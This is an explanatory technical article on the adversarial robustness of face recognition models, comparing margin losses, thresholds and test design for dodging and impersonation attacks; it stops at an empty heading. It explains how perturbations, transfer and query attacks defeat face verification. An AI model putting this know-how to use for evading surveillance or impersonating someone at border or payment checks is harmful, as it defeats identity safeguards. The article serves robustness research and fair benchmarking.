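# Adversarial Robustness of Face Recognition Models: Comparing ArcFace, CosFace, AdaFace and Their Backbones Under Attack

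## How a face recognition model decides and what an attack changes

Face recognition automatically compares faces in photographs or video to establish who someone is. Phone makers use it to unlock phones, airports use it to check travellers against their passports, and investigators use it to search collections of photographs. Most current research models learn with a margin loss, a training objective that requires extra separation between one person's images and another's. ArcFace, CosFace and AdaFace are well-known margin losses, and models trained with them exceed 99% accuracy on the standard tests.

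Like other neural networks, these models are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are images that someone has altered, usually by amounts too small to see, so that a model gets them wrong. In face recognition, the model either fails to match a person to their own photograph or matches them to somebody else's. Researchers attack these models to find out how large a change it takes to cause an error, and whether the choice of loss or network makes any difference.

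### From photograph to decision

A face recognition system works in two phases, which Kim, Jain and Liu (2025), in *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition*, call enrolment and recognition. At enrolment, the system computes a compact numerical template from a photograph of a known person and stores the template. At recognition, it puts a new photograph through the same steps to compute a second template, then compares the two templates.

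First, a detector finds the face. MTCNN and RetinaFace, two widely used detectors, also locate landmarks such as the eyes, nose and mouth. Alignment then rotates, scales and shifts the picture until the landmarks sit at fixed positions. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) reports that alignment raised the accuracy of Google's FaceNet model from 98.87% to 99.63%, which removes about two thirds of its errors. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) aligns each face on five facial points and crops it to a square of 112 by 112 pixels, a format that many later models have kept. With three colour values per pixel, the crop contains 37,632 numbers.

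The backbone is the network that turns the crop into an embedding. One common backbone is IResNet50, a convolutional network with about 43.6 million parameters that can process more than 1,400 faces a second on a consumer graphics card. The ArcFace models output a vector of 512 numbers per face. Scaling this vector to length one gives the embedding, a point on a sphere in 512 dimensions, so only its direction matters. No single number represents the width of a nose or the colour of an eye. Kim and colleagues point out that scars, expression and age all blend into the same vector, and that it is hard to tell which of them produced a given match.

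The system compares two faces by computing the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. If the cosine is above a threshold, the system classifies the faces as the same person. The operator chooses this threshold after training, and a higher threshold makes the same model stricter.

### Verification, identification and the LFW dataset

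Verification is a one-to-one comparison, such as checking whether a traveller matches a passport photo. Identification searches a gallery of many enrolled people for the one in the picture. In a closed search, the person is always in the gallery, so the system only has to rank the candidates. In an open search, such as a watchlist check, the correct result is often that the person is not in the gallery.

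Identification compares a face with everyone in a gallery, so errors become more likely as the gallery grows. Kim and colleagues show this on surveillance footage of 202 people. The correct person ranked first in 62.0% of searches when the gallery held only those 202 people, and in 48.4% after the researchers added 10,000 strangers. Most research on adversarial attacks concerns verification, where the test is a simple list of image pairs.

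The people in those pairs should be absent from the training data, because a test on people from the training set would partly measure how well the network remembers them. Overlap is an easy mistake to make, because researchers collect both training and test sets from the public web, largely from pictures of celebrities. During training, the backbone carries an extra layer with one output per training identity, about 85,000 in the dataset that Deng and colleagues used for their largest models, and the whole network learns to name the person in each picture. A bank or a border agency needs to recognise people outside that set and cannot retrain the network for each new customer, so ArcFace discards the extra layer after training and keeps only the part that computes embeddings.

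The rule that nobody in a test pair may appear in the matching training set goes back to *Labeled Faces in the Wild* (LFW; Huang, Ramesh and colleagues, 2007), the dataset that most attack studies still use. LFW has 13,233 pictures of 5,749 people, gathered from news articles to show faces as they occur in everyday life, with no control over pose, lighting or expression. Its standard test has 6,000 pairs in ten parts, each with 300 pairs of the same person and 300 pairs of different people.

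Accuracy on unaltered LFW images has little room to improve. The largest ArcFace model scores 99.83%, or about ten errors in 6,000 pairs. The dataset's home page, *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, lists seven supposedly matching pairs in the standard test that show two different people, so a model that judged every pair correctly would score about 99.88%. The page also quotes the makers of a harder variant, who found almost all of the different-person pairs easy to tell apart because the people were paired at random. A real impostor may well pick a victim who looks like them. The page adds that LFW was never a tool for vetting commercial products, and that verification results are a poor guide to performance in one-to-many search.

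### False accepts and the choice of threshold

A verification system can wrongly accept a pair of different people or wrongly reject a pair of the same person. Two rates describe its behaviour at a given threshold:

- False accept rate (FAR) = pairs of different people that the model accepts ÷ all pairs of different people
- True accept rate (TAR) = pairs of the same person that the model accepts ÷ all pairs of the same person

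Raising the cosine threshold lowers both the true accept rate (TAR) and the false accept rate (FAR), so a TAR is meaningful only when reported with the FAR at the same threshold. Official evaluations often use the terms false match rate, which corresponds to the FAR, and false non-match rate, which is one minus the TAR.

Operators usually fix the FAR first and accept whatever TAR results. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/329* (2019) sets out the biometric specifications for the Entry/Exit System, the EU's register of border crossings by travellers from outside the bloc. According to Biometric Update's *EU sets biometric standards for Entry/Exit System*, face verification there must reach a TAR above 99% at a FAR of 0.05%.

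Most studies that use LFW instead choose the threshold that gives the highest accuracy over its 6,000 pairs. Since half of the pairs match and half do not, this treats false accepts and false rejects as equally bad, and it does not control the FAR. An accuracy of 99.7% means about 18 errors, which could be any mix of false accepts and false rejects. The FAR could therefore be anywhere from zero, if all 18 were false rejects, to 0.6%, if all were false accepts, which is twelve times the European limit.

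LFW is also too small to settle the matter. It has 3,000 different-person pairs, so a FAR of 0.1% corresponds to three false accepts, and a single additional or missing one changes the estimate by a third. Frontex, the EU's border agency, recommends at least 30,000 impostor comparisons for measuring a gate's face matching at that level (*Best Practice Technical Guidelines for Automated Border Control Systems*, 2015). Larger research datasets make it possible to measure even lower rates. IJB-C, a collection of photographs and video frames, has about 15.6 million impostor comparisons. On it, Deng and colleagues report a TAR of 95.6% at a FAR of 0.01% for an ArcFace model with the same design and training data as the one that scores 99.83% on LFW. The model therefore rejects about one genuine comparison in 23. Its score is lower than on LFW partly because the FAR is stricter and partly because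 the pictures are harder.

### Converting one threshold into another

Papers state thresholds as cosines, angles or distances, and a reader who wants to compare them has to convert. For two vectors a and b of length one, separated by an angle θ, the squared distance d is

d = ‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2 a·b = 2 − 2 cos θ

The squared distance d between two unit-length embeddings is 0 when they are identical, 2 when they are perpendicular and 4 when they point in opposite directions. The angle θ between them satisfies cos θ = 1 − d/2.

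Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020) tuned a threshold on LFW for each model in *RobFR*, a benchmark of face recognition models under attack. The threshold for ArcFace on an IResNet50 backbone was 1.445. Subtracting half of that from 1 gives a cosine of 0.2775, which corresponds to an angle of just under 74 degrees. The table applies the same conversion to four more of their models.

| Model | Threshold as squared distance | As cosine | As angle |
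|---|---|---|---|
| SphereFace loss, IResNet50 | 1.277 | 0.362 | 68.8° |
| ArcFace, public checkpoint | 1.432 | 0.284 | 73.5° |
| ArcFace loss, IResNet50 | 1.445 | 0.278 | 73.9° |
| CosFace loss, IResNet50 | 1.552 | 0.224 | 77.1° |
| CosFace loss, MobileNet | 1.683 | 0.159 | 80.9° |

The twelve-degree spread is a reason to tune each model separately. A shared cosine threshold of 0.28 would be stricter than the best LFW setting for the MobileNet model and more lenient than the best one for SphereFace. Yang and colleagues call their threshold Euclidean, but it applies to the squared distance. Reading 1.445 as the plain distance gives an angle of about 92.5 degrees, and a system with that setting would accept a great many strangers.

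### What an attack changes

The attacker changes the picture without altering the model or the threshold. Tampering with the training data is a separate attack, called poisoning. Let x be the attacker's own image, r the reference image on file, x′ the altered image, and D the squared distance between two embeddings. The attacker has one of two goals.

In dodging, x and r show the same person, and the attacker wants the system to miss the match:

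maximise D(x′, r) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

In impersonation, x and r show different people, and the attacker wants the system to find a match:

minimise D(x′, r) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Kilany and Mahfouz call dodging "obfuscation". Either attack succeeds once the distance crosses the threshold, and any further movement gives the attacker a safety margin. Unlike the formulas for attacks on ordinary image classifiers, neither formula contains a name or a class label, because the network no longer has an output for each person. The attacker can only move the altered image's embedding toward or away from the reference image's embedding.

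The threshold thus determines how far an attacker has to move the embedding, and a stricter threshold makes impersonation harder but dodging easier. Two random directions in 512 dimensions are almost always within a few degrees of perpendicular. An impersonator who starts 90 degrees from the victim has to move 16 degrees closer to reach ArcFace's LFW threshold of 74 degrees. If an operator tightens the threshold to a cosine of 0.40, or about 66 degrees, to meet a low FAR, the impersonator has to move 24 degrees. A dodger whose two photographs are 40 degrees apart then has to move them only 26 degrees further apart, instead of 34. An attack success rate measured at the LFW threshold therefore does not apply to a border gate with a stricter threshold, even if the model is the same.

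The symbol ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change that the attacker may make. It keeps the altered picture close to the original, since otherwise the attacker could simply submit a photograph of the victim. Two ways of measuring the change are common:

- The ℓ∞ budget limits every colour value separately. With ε = 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, each of the 37,632 numbers in the crop may move up or down by at most 8, about 3% of the range.
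- The ℓ2 budget limits the square root of the summed squares of all the changes, so the attacker may change a few pixels a lot and leave the rest alone.

Raw ℓ2 values grow with the size of the image, so Yang and colleagues divide by the square root of the number of values in the image, which gives a root-mean-square change per value. Their ℓ2 budget of 4 corresponds to a raw value of about 776 on a 112 by 112 crop. An attacker could reach it by changing every value by 4, or one value in a hundred by 40. Budgets from papers that normalise and papers that do not are comparable only after conversion to the same scale.

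Small changes to an image's pixels can have a large effect because the attacker coordinates them. Camera noise pushes the embedding in thousands of unrelated directions, and these pushes mostly cancel out. An attacker picks the sign of each change so that all of them push the embedding in the same direction.

In the benchmark, faces are detected and aligned before the attack, and the budget applies to the finished crop. This assumes that the attacker can feed pixels straight into the backbone. Someone standing in front of a camera cannot do that and has to use objects such as printed glasses or masks, which are subject to different constraints. The Frontex guidelines recommend that border gates check for a live face to guard against photographs and masks held up to the lens.

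### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target model's weights and can use them to compute how each pixel affects the embedding. This gives the attacker the greatest possible advantage, and testers use white-box attacks to look for a model's worst case. Kilany and Mahfouz observe that companies seldom publish the weights of the systems they run.

An attacker who doesn't have the target model's weights can compute the altered image on a different model, called the surrogate, and then try it on the target. This transfer attack works to the extent that the two models make the same mistakes. Surrogates are available for free, since Deng and colleagues released their training data, code and trained models with their paper. A query attack needs no surrogate. The attacker submits a picture to the live system, reads the similarity score or just the yes-or-no decision,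 adjusts the picture and submits it again. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which such an attack succeeded against a commercial face recognition service. A query attack may take many attempts, which an operator can notice or limit. The literature calls both transfer and query attacks black-box attacks, although they require different defences.

Some attacks fall between white-box and black-box. The attacker trains an image generator with full access to a face recognition model, then produces altered faces without using that model again. Kilany and Mahfouz call these attacks semi-white-box.

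### Where it matters

Whether impersonation or dodging is the danger depends on the use. For face payments and locked phones it is impersonation, because a successful attacker gets at someone else's money or data, while a dodger is only locked out. The same is true at an automated border gate, where a false match lets the holder of another person's passport through, while a failed match normally sends the traveller to an officer. In surveillance the danger is dodging, because a person on a watchlist gains by not being matched. An applicant for a second passport under a false name also gains by dodging, because the passport authority then searches its files for the same face and finds nothing. Such errors could matter in a growing number of places. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/875* (2025) set the start date for a single biometric matching service that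 several EU border and visa systems will share.

Some people use dodging to protect their privacy, and few would call them attackers. Companies and researchers have collected faces from the web on a very large scale, often without consent, and the largest known database reportedly holds 50 billion. Privacy tools alter a photograph before its owner posts it, so that a face search will not connect it to their other pictures. Like other dodging attacks, these tools maximise embedding distance within a budget. The owner rarely has access to the search model, so this is a transfer attack, and a model that resists it better gives the owner less protection.

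## What margin losses train and why that need not stop an attack

An attack succeeds by turning an embedding past the threshold, so keeping embeddings well clear of the threshold might make a model hard to attack. Margin losses have a similar aim. *Alpha Divergence Losses for Biometric Verification* (Koutsianos, Mosner and colleagues, 2025) calls two of them, CosFace and ArcFace, the de facto standard in face and speaker recognition. Whether these losses also protect against small pixel changes depends on what their formulas constrain.

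### Softmax loss and class centres

Let v be the vector that the backbone computes from an image, before scaling to length one. For each training identity j, the extra layer used only during training holds a vector W_j and a number b_j, and it gives the image a score, called a logit:

z_j = W_j · v + b_j

The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities that add up to one. The softmax loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability for the correct identity y:

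L = −log( e^(z_y) / Σ_j e^(z_j) )

Training adjusts the backbone and the extra layer together to lower the average of L over all images.

The product W_j · v equals ‖W_j‖ ‖v‖ cos θ_j, where θ_j is the angle between W_j and v. The network can therefore lower the loss by making v longer, but this doesn't help recognition, because the finished system compares faces by angle alone. *CosFace* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) points out that the network does this mostly for easy images. Most newer losses prevent it by setting b_j to zero, scaling W_j and v to length one, and multiplying every cosine by a fixed number s, usually 64. The logit becomes s·cos θ_j, and W_j acts as a class centre, the direction around which the embeddings of person j gather.

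The scale s is needed because a cosine cannot exceed 1. With 10,573 identities and no scaling, an image on its own centre and perpendicular to all the other centres would get a probability of only 0.03% for the correct identity.

### The margin formulas

A margin loss replaces the cosine for the correct identity with a smaller value t(θ_y) and leaves the other cosines alone:

L = −log( e^(s·t(θ_y)) / ( e^(s·t(θ_y)) + Σ_(j≠y) e^(s·cos θ_j) ) )

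To reach the same loss as before, the image has to lie closer to its centre. The losses differ in the function t, where m is the margin:

| Loss | t(θ) | Typical m |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised softmax | cos θ | none |
| SphereFace | cos(mθ), for θ up to 180°/m | 1.35 |
| CosFace, AM-Softmax | cos θ − m | 0.35 |
| ArcFace | cos(θ + m) | 0.5 radians (28.6°) |
| AdaFace | cos(θ + g_angle) − g_add | 0.4 |

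Liu, Wen and colleagues (2017) introduced the multiplied angle in *SphereFace*, with a whole number for m and the length of v in place of s. Because cos(mθ) would start to rise again once θ passes 180°/m, they continue the curve downwards with t(θ) = (−1)^k cos(mθ) − 2k, where k counts how many times 180°/m fits into θ. At m = 4, an image 60 degrees from its centre gets a t of −1.5, lower than any cosine. To keep training from diverging, they mix in the ordinary cosine and reduce its weight during training. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Additive Margin Softmax for Face Verification*, estimate that the final mixture behaves like m = 1.5. The value of 1.35 comes from a later version by Deng and colleagues that needs no mixing. *SphereFace Revived* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2021) still described SphereFace's training as severely unstable and proposed a more stable variant. Two models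 labelled "SphereFace" may therefore have been trained with different margins.

CosFace and AM-Softmax, the loss in *Additive Margin Softmax for Face Verification*, have the same formula. Both papers use a margin of 0.35, but CosFace uses a scale of 64 and AM-Softmax a scale of 30. In RobFR, Yang and colleagues treat them as separate losses and train an IResNet50 model with each. The best LFW threshold is 77.1 degrees for the CosFace model and 62.7 degrees for the AM-Softmax model. Since the formula is the same, the difference must come from the settings or another part of training.

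ArcFace adds its margin to the angle between an image and its class centre. In an ArcFace model that Deng and colleagues trained on about 10,000 people, the average distance from a class centre to its nearest neighbour was 72 degrees. For two centres that far apart, normalised softmax puts the border between the identities midway, 36 degrees from each centre. ArcFace requires an image to be 28.6 degrees closer to its own centre than to the other, so each identity's region ends 21.7 degrees from its centre, leaving an empty strip 28.6 degrees wide between the regions. The strip is about 35 degrees wide with CosFace and 11 degrees with SphereFace at m = 1.35.

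The loss falls smoothly as an image approaches its centre, so training can stop with images still inside the strip. Li, Nai and Wang (2021), in *Real Additive Margin Softmax for Speaker Verification*, conclude that training with AM-Softmax is not true maximum-margin training.

### How AdaFace uses image quality

Some training images are too blurred or small for anyone to identify the person. A loss that concentrates on hard images pushes the network to fit these too, using clues such as the colour of clothing. *AdaFace* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2022) therefore emphasises hard images only when their quality is high.

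They estimate quality from the length of v, which the other normalised losses discard. The quality indicator q compares this length with the lengths for other training images:

q = h · (‖v‖ − μ) / σ, cut off at −1 and 1

Here μ and σ are a running mean and standard deviation of the lengths, and h is 0.33. The indicator then sets the two parts of the margin:

g_angle = −m·q  and  g_add = m·q + m

This gives three landmark cases:

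- At q = −1 (low quality), t = cos(θ + m), which is ArcFace.
- At q = 0 (middle quality), t = cos θ − m, which is CosFace.
- At q = 1 (high quality), t = cos(θ − m) − 2m, a negative angular margin with a larger subtraction.

With h at 0.33, q reaches −1 or 1 only when a length is about three standard deviations from the mean. If the lengths roughly follow a normal distribution, about two thirds of images have a q between −0.33 and 0.33. For most images, AdaFace is therefore close to CosFace, with a slight tilt in either direction. Kim and colleagues treat q as a constant during training, so training does not push the network to shorten v.

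The tilt changes how much each image influences training. This influence is proportional to the slope of t with respect to cos θ, which is 1 at every angle for CosFace and sin(θ + a) / sin θ for an angular margin a. Under AdaFace, the slope for a low-quality image falls from 1.60 at 30 degrees from its centre to 0.92 at 90 degrees, so low-quality images close to their centre have more influence than those far from it. For a high-quality image, the slope rises from 0.25 to 0.92 over the same range, so the images far from their centre have more influence.

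The evidence that length reflects quality is mixed. Kim and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between length and a general image-quality score on 1,534 training images. Dilaver and Riggan (2026), in *Low-Quality Face Recognition using Center Aligned Representations and Local Margin Constraints*, found a correlation of only about 0.10 on 1,000 images using SER-FIQ, a quality measure designed specifically for faces. Kim and colleagues had also cropped, blurred and recoloured some of their images at random, which may have made differences in quality easier to detect.

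### One training image under each loss

This example uses a training image whose embedding is 60 degrees from its class centre, and a scale of 64. The last column gives the losses calculated from the logits under a simplification from *ExpFace* (Zheng, 2025): there are 10,573 identities, and all the other class centres are perpendicular to the embedding.

| Loss | t(60°) | Logit | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
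| Normalised softmax | cos 60° = 0.500 | 32.0 | below 0.000001 |
| SphereFace, m = 1.35 | cos 81° = 0.156 | 10.0 | 0.39 |
| CosFace, m = 0.35 | 0.5 − 0.35 = 0.150 | 9.6 | 0.54 |
| ArcFace, m = 0.5 | cos 88.6° = 0.024 | 1.5 | 7.76 |
| AdaFace, m = 0.4, low quality | cos 82.9° = 0.123 | 7.9 | 1.60 |
| AdaFace, m = 0.4, middle quality | 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.100 | 6.4 | 2.92 |
| AdaFace, m = 0.4, high quality | cos 37.1° − 0.8 = −0.002 | −0.1 | 9.41 |

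Under normalised softmax, the loss at 60 degrees is practically zero, so training barely moves the image any closer to the centre. But 60 degrees is too far for verification. Two photographs 60 degrees from the same centre, in unrelated directions, are 75.5 degrees apart, and a system with ArcFace's LFW threshold of 74 degrees would reject the match. With a margin, the loss at 60 degrees is still substantial, so training keeps moving the image towards the centre. If both photographs were 30 degrees from the centre instead, they would be only 41 degrees apart.

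At 60 degrees, ArcFace lowers the cosine by 0.476 and CosFace lowers it by 0.35, but the two reductions are equal at about 31 degrees. Deng and colleagues report that angles start near 90 degrees and end near 30 during ArcFace training, so the difference shrinks as training proceeds. The two losses therefore differ more in how they treat badly placed images than in where well-placed images end up.

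Few images reach the extremes shown in the AdaFace rows for low and high quality. The logit is 7.3 at one standard deviation below the mean length and 5.0 at one standard deviation above it.

### Why a margin might protect against attacks

Wang and colleagues argue in *CosFace* that a margin makes a model more robust. Without one, they write, "any small perturbation around the decision boundary can change the decision". A margin keeps images further from the boundary, so a small perturbation is less likely to move them across it.

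Margin losses may make face verification harder to attack, though each step of the argument needs checking. The margin draws images of the same person together, so a matching pair starts further inside the threshold and a dodging attack has to turn the embedding further to avoid a match. It also separates different people, so an impersonation attack has to turn the embedding further to create one. If a larger turn takes a larger pixel change, margin losses should raise the minimum perturbation.

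The margin applies to training images and their class centres, but an attack involves two photographs of people the network has never seen, and the class centres are discarded after training. Some of the benefit still carries over. Deng and colleagues measured the average angle between an image and the mean embedding of the person it shows. Compared with normalised softmax, ArcFace reduced this angle from 50.5 to 38.5 degrees on the training data and from 34.0 to 28.1 degrees on LFW, a reduction about half as large. The separation between people carried over less well. The average angle from one person's mean embedding to the nearest other person's grew from 59.2 to 65.8 degrees on the training data but only from 65.6 to 66.6 degrees on LFW, which would make impersonation hardly any more difficult.

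How far an attacker must turn an embedding also depends on the model's threshold. RobFR includes a plain softmax model with the same IResNet50 backbone as its ArcFace model. Their best LFW thresholds are 70.0 degrees for softmax and 73.9 degrees for ArcFace. An impersonator who starts 90 degrees from the victim therefore has to turn the embedding 20 degrees to fool the softmax model but 16 degrees to fool the ArcFace model. In this case, the margin loss reduces the turn needed for impersonation, but the higher threshold makes dodging harder.

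The argument is weakest where it moves from angles to pixels. Wang and colleagues' perturbation shifts the embedding, but an attacker changes the image, and no margin formula limits how far the embedding turns when the pixels change. The loss depends only on the embeddings of the training images. Two networks could compute identical embeddings for those images, and so have identical losses, while one network's embeddings shift far more when the images change slightly.

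A margin could even increase this sensitivity. Suppose two look-alikes have embeddings 59 degrees apart under normalised softmax and 66 degrees apart under ArcFace. If someone gradually blends one photograph into the other, the ArcFace embedding has to turn at least 66 degrees over the same pixel distance, so its minimum average rate of turning is about 12% higher. Drawing together images of the same person has the opposite effect, because the embedding then has to react less to changes in pose or lighting. The formulas do not determine which effect is stronger in the directions an attacker would choose.

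The length of v matters too, because a given sideways shift turns a short v through a larger angle than a long one. The normalised losses depend only on direction, so they place no lower limit on the length.

Research on Lipschitz networks, which have a known limit on how fast their output can change, puts the same point in general terms. For an ordinary classifier, the margin is the lead of the top score over the runner-up. The Lipschitz constant L is the largest possible ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that caused it. The review *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) gives the radius within which no change to the input can alter the decision as

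radius = margin / (L·√2)

A large margin does not guarantee robustness when it is divided by an unknown, possibly very large L. Similarly, Yang and colleagues found in experiments that learning more discriminative features did not substantially improve robustness.

### Estimating the minimum perturbation

A simple estimate shows how the angular gap and the sensitivity combine. Let φ be the angle between the attacker's image and the reference image, and let τ be the threshold expressed as an angle. Changing pixel value i by a small amount δ_i changes φ by roughly δ_i · ∂φ/∂x_i. Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the attacker can change every value by ε and choose each sign so that all the contributions add up. The total turn is then about ε·S, where

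S = Σ_i |∂φ/∂x_i|

is the local sensitivity in degrees per pixel level, one level being one step on the scale from 0 to 255. The attack succeeds once the turn covers the gap, so

minimum perturbation ≈ |τ − φ| / S

For an ℓ2 budget, the same reasoning applies with the square root of the summed squares of the derivatives in place of S.

Suppose two photographs of the same person are 40 degrees apart and the threshold is 74 degrees, which leaves a gap of 34 degrees. If the sensitivity is 20 degrees per level, the minimum perturbation is 34 / 20 = 1.7 levels out of 255. I chose the sensitivity for illustration, but the result is close to the median of 1.72 levels that Yang and colleagues found for dodging attacks on their ArcFace model with an IResNet50 backbone.

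A sensitivity of 20 degrees per level can arise without any single pixel being important. If all 37,632 values in the crop contribute equally, each contributes about 0.0005 degrees. Changing every value by one level with random signs would typically turn the embedding by only about 0.1 degrees towards or away from the reference, about 200 times less than with coordinated signs.

The estimate also shows that a wider gap alone achieves little. If a margin loss widened the gap from 28 to 34 degrees at the same sensitivity, the minimum perturbation would rise from 1.4 to 1.7 levels. An increase in sensitivity from 20 to 24 degrees per level would cancel that gain. Even if the model gave both photographs the same embedding, the gap could not exceed the threshold of 74 degrees, and at 20 degrees per level the attacker would need only 3.7 levels. To withstand a budget of 8 levels, such a model would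 need an average sensitivity below about 9 degrees per level. Reducing sensitivity has no comparable limit, so it offers far more room for improvement.

### Where the linear estimate fails

The estimate assumes that the sensitivity stays the same as the image changes. If it did, a single step would be the best possible attack. Yang and colleagues tested the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step, and the basic iterative method (BIM), which takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each. For dodging attacks on the same ArcFace model, FGSM needed a median of 2.39 levels, 39% more than BIM's 1.72. The best direction evidently changes within two levels of the original image.

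Sensitivity also varies from pair to pair and between the two kinds of attack. At 20 degrees per level, an impersonator would need 0.8 levels to close a 16-degree gap, but the measured median for impersonation on this model was 1.25 levels. A tester therefore cannot apply sensitivity measured on matching pairs to pairs of different people.

The formula also fails if the attacker starts from the reference photograph itself, because the squared distance and its gradient are both zero there, leaving the attack no direction to follow. A small random change to the starting image solves this. Pixel values near 0 or 255 have little room to move in one direction, which makes the real attack weaker than the estimate. An ordinary image file stores whole numbers, so an attacker who needs to change a pixel value by 1.7 levels has to round the change to 1 or 2, and rounding can undo an attack that only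 just succeeded.

The result is only an estimate of what an attacker needs, and it could be too high or too low. A guarantee requires a limit on the network's sensitivity everywhere around the image. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) sets out the corresponding theorem for classifiers under different measures of change, and *LipSim* (2023) applies the idea to embeddings of length one. If the network is 1-Lipschitz, the embedding never moves further than the image does. A dodger who has to cross a gap of 34 degrees must move the embedding a straight-line distance of 0.585, so the raw ℓ2 change to the image must also be at least 0.585, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. On a 112 by 112 crop, that is a root-mean-square change of about 0.77 levels out of 255.

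With such a limit, a wider angular gap does guarantee robustness to larger perturbations. *Lipschitz Thinking* warns that a 1-Lipschitz network trained without regard to the margin can give guarantees that are correct but close to zero, so the training loss must also enforce a margin.

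## Setting up a fair test

The minimum perturbation depends on the model, the two photographs, the threshold and the attack. To compare models fairly, a tester has to use the same pairs of photographs and the same attacks for all of them, and set every threshold by the same rule. To find out which loss resists attack better, the tester should also use models with the same backbone and training data.

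### Choosing the pairs

LFW's standard list has 3,000 same-person pairs for testing dodging and 3,000 different-person pairs for testing impersonation. Using it lets a tester compare results with most earlier work. But the different-person pairs are random, so to represent an attacker who picks a look-alike, the tester can instead pair each person with the most similar stranger. A model outside the comparison should choose these pairs, because they would be unusually hard for whichever model chose them.

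Dodging tests also require choosing a reference image. Many privacy studies compare the altered photograph with its own original, which requires only one picture per person. RobFR compares it with a second photograph of the person, which makes dodging easier because the two embeddings start some way apart. But a real search system may hold several photographs of someone, and a dodger has to avoid matching any of them.

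The number of pairs limits how small a difference the test can detect. If half of the attacks succeed, the 95% margin of error is about 1.8 percentage points with 3,000 independent pairs and 5.7 points with 300. Pairs that share people are not independent, so the true margin is somewhat wider.

### Setting the thresholds

Yang and colleagues set each model's threshold to the value that gave the highest accuracy on the test pairs. This needs no extra data, and anyone who wants to compare new results with RobFR has to do the same. Kilany and Mahfouz describe two other operating points: the equal error rate, where false accepts and false rejects are equally frequent, and a false accept rate (FAR) chosen in advance. A fixed FAR holds all models to the same security requirement, but LFW has too few different-person pairs to measure a low FAR.

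A looser threshold makes dodging harder and impersonation easier. *How Private is Private?* (2026), a comparison of privacy tools, shows how much the threshold can affect dodging. One of the tools, the TI-DIM attack, randomly transforms the image and smooths the gradient at each step. The table gives the share of faces that a group of recognition models no longer matched to the original photograph.

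| FAR | Cosine threshold | As angle | Faces no longer matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.172 | 80.1° | 85.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.247 | 75.7° | 93.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.316 | 71.6° | 97.1% |

The altered images are the same in every row, but the share of failed attacks falls from 14.1% to 2.9%. Impersonation attacks show the opposite trend, failing more often as the threshold tightens. In *Breaking High Confidence* (2026), a baseline impersonation attack on a commercial service succeeded at most 0.60% of the time at a tight threshold, but noticeably more often at moderate ones.

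A rate at a fixed FAR may measure something other than attack success on a recognition model. Rosberg, Englund and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks and Identity Leakage in De-Identification Systems*, studied software that hides a person's identity by replacing their face with a synthetic one. They perturbed each photograph, ran the software on it and counted how often a recognition model still matched the synthetic face to the original person. When they used ArcFace, the model inside the software, both to compute the attacks and to match the faces, identity leaked for 21.9%, 17.4% and 8.7% of faces at FARs of 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001%. The rates fall because a stricter threshold accepts fewer matches of any kind, so the drop is not evidence that ArcFace becomes harder to attack.

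The threshold can also change the size of one attacker's advantage over another. When Rosberg and colleagues computed the attacks on CosFace instead, the leakage was 7.8% at a FAR of 0.1% and 1.0% at 0.001%. Access to the target model therefore made the attack about three times as effective at the first threshold and eight times at the second.

A FAR quoted from another paper may be wrong for a new test. In *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026) examined thirteen face-privacy methods and found that ten used the same four thresholds from 2021, which supposedly give a FAR of 1%. They measured the actual FAR on aligned face crops and again on whole photographs shrunk to the model's input size.

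| Model | Inherited cosine threshold | FAR on aligned crops | FAR on whole photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 0.167 | 1.41% | 2.32% |
| IRSE50 | 0.241 | 1.82% | 3.67% |
| FaceNet | 0.409 | 2.04% | 2.38% |
| MobileFace | 0.302 | 0.79% | 5.36% |

Whole photographs share backgrounds and framing, which makes the embeddings of different people more similar. Most of the thirteen methods feed the model whole or loosely cropped photographs, so the inherited thresholds are too lenient for them. This understates the success of dodging attacks and overstates that of impersonation attacks. When Parlayıcı and colleagues reran two impersonation tools that add make-up to a photograph, correcting the thresholds cut the measured success rate of AMT-GAN from 30.2% to 14.1% and of DiffAM from 31.6% to 14.7%.

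Thresholds can distort a comparison of losses in the same way. In RobFR's BIM tests on the IResNet50 backbone, dodging took a median of 1.78 levels against the CosFace model and 1.66 against the softmax model. Impersonation took 1.09 levels against CosFace and 1.41 against softmax. CosFace looks stronger against dodging and weaker against impersonation, but its looser threshold (77.1 degrees, compared with 70.0 for softmax) could produce this pattern even if the loss made no difference. A second set of results at a shared FAR would help separate the effect of the loss from that of the threshold.

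### Goal, knowledge and budget

Researchers should report dodging and impersonation results separately, because an average could hide that a model is very weak against one of the attacks.

White-box attacks suit a comparison of models because the result doesn't depend on the choice of surrogate. Transfer attacks are closer to what most real attackers can do, but a model may do well against them only because it differs from the surrogate. Researchers also need to state whether the target is the recognition model alone or a complete system. *Adversarial Attacks on Both Face Recognition and Face Anti-spoofing Models* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that existing transfer attacks succeeded on 21 to 44% of pairs against the recognition model alone, but on only about 1% when they also had to pass a liveness check.

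The budget should suit the attack. Standard models fail under white-box attacks with budgets of one or two levels, so a useful test needs several budgets in that range. Transfer attacks need larger budgets. Yang and colleagues allowed 8 levels under ℓ∞, and Parlayıcı and colleagues mostly used 16. A report should state the norm, the pixel scale, any normalisation, and whether the budget applies to the original photograph or to the finished crop.

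The file format matters at small perturbation budgets because PNG files round pixel values to whole levels. *Face Robustness Benchmark*, the RobFR code repository published by ShawnXYang, saves white-box images as numerical arrays and transfer images as PNG files, so the published white-box minimums leave out the effect of this rounding.

### Attacks of rising strength

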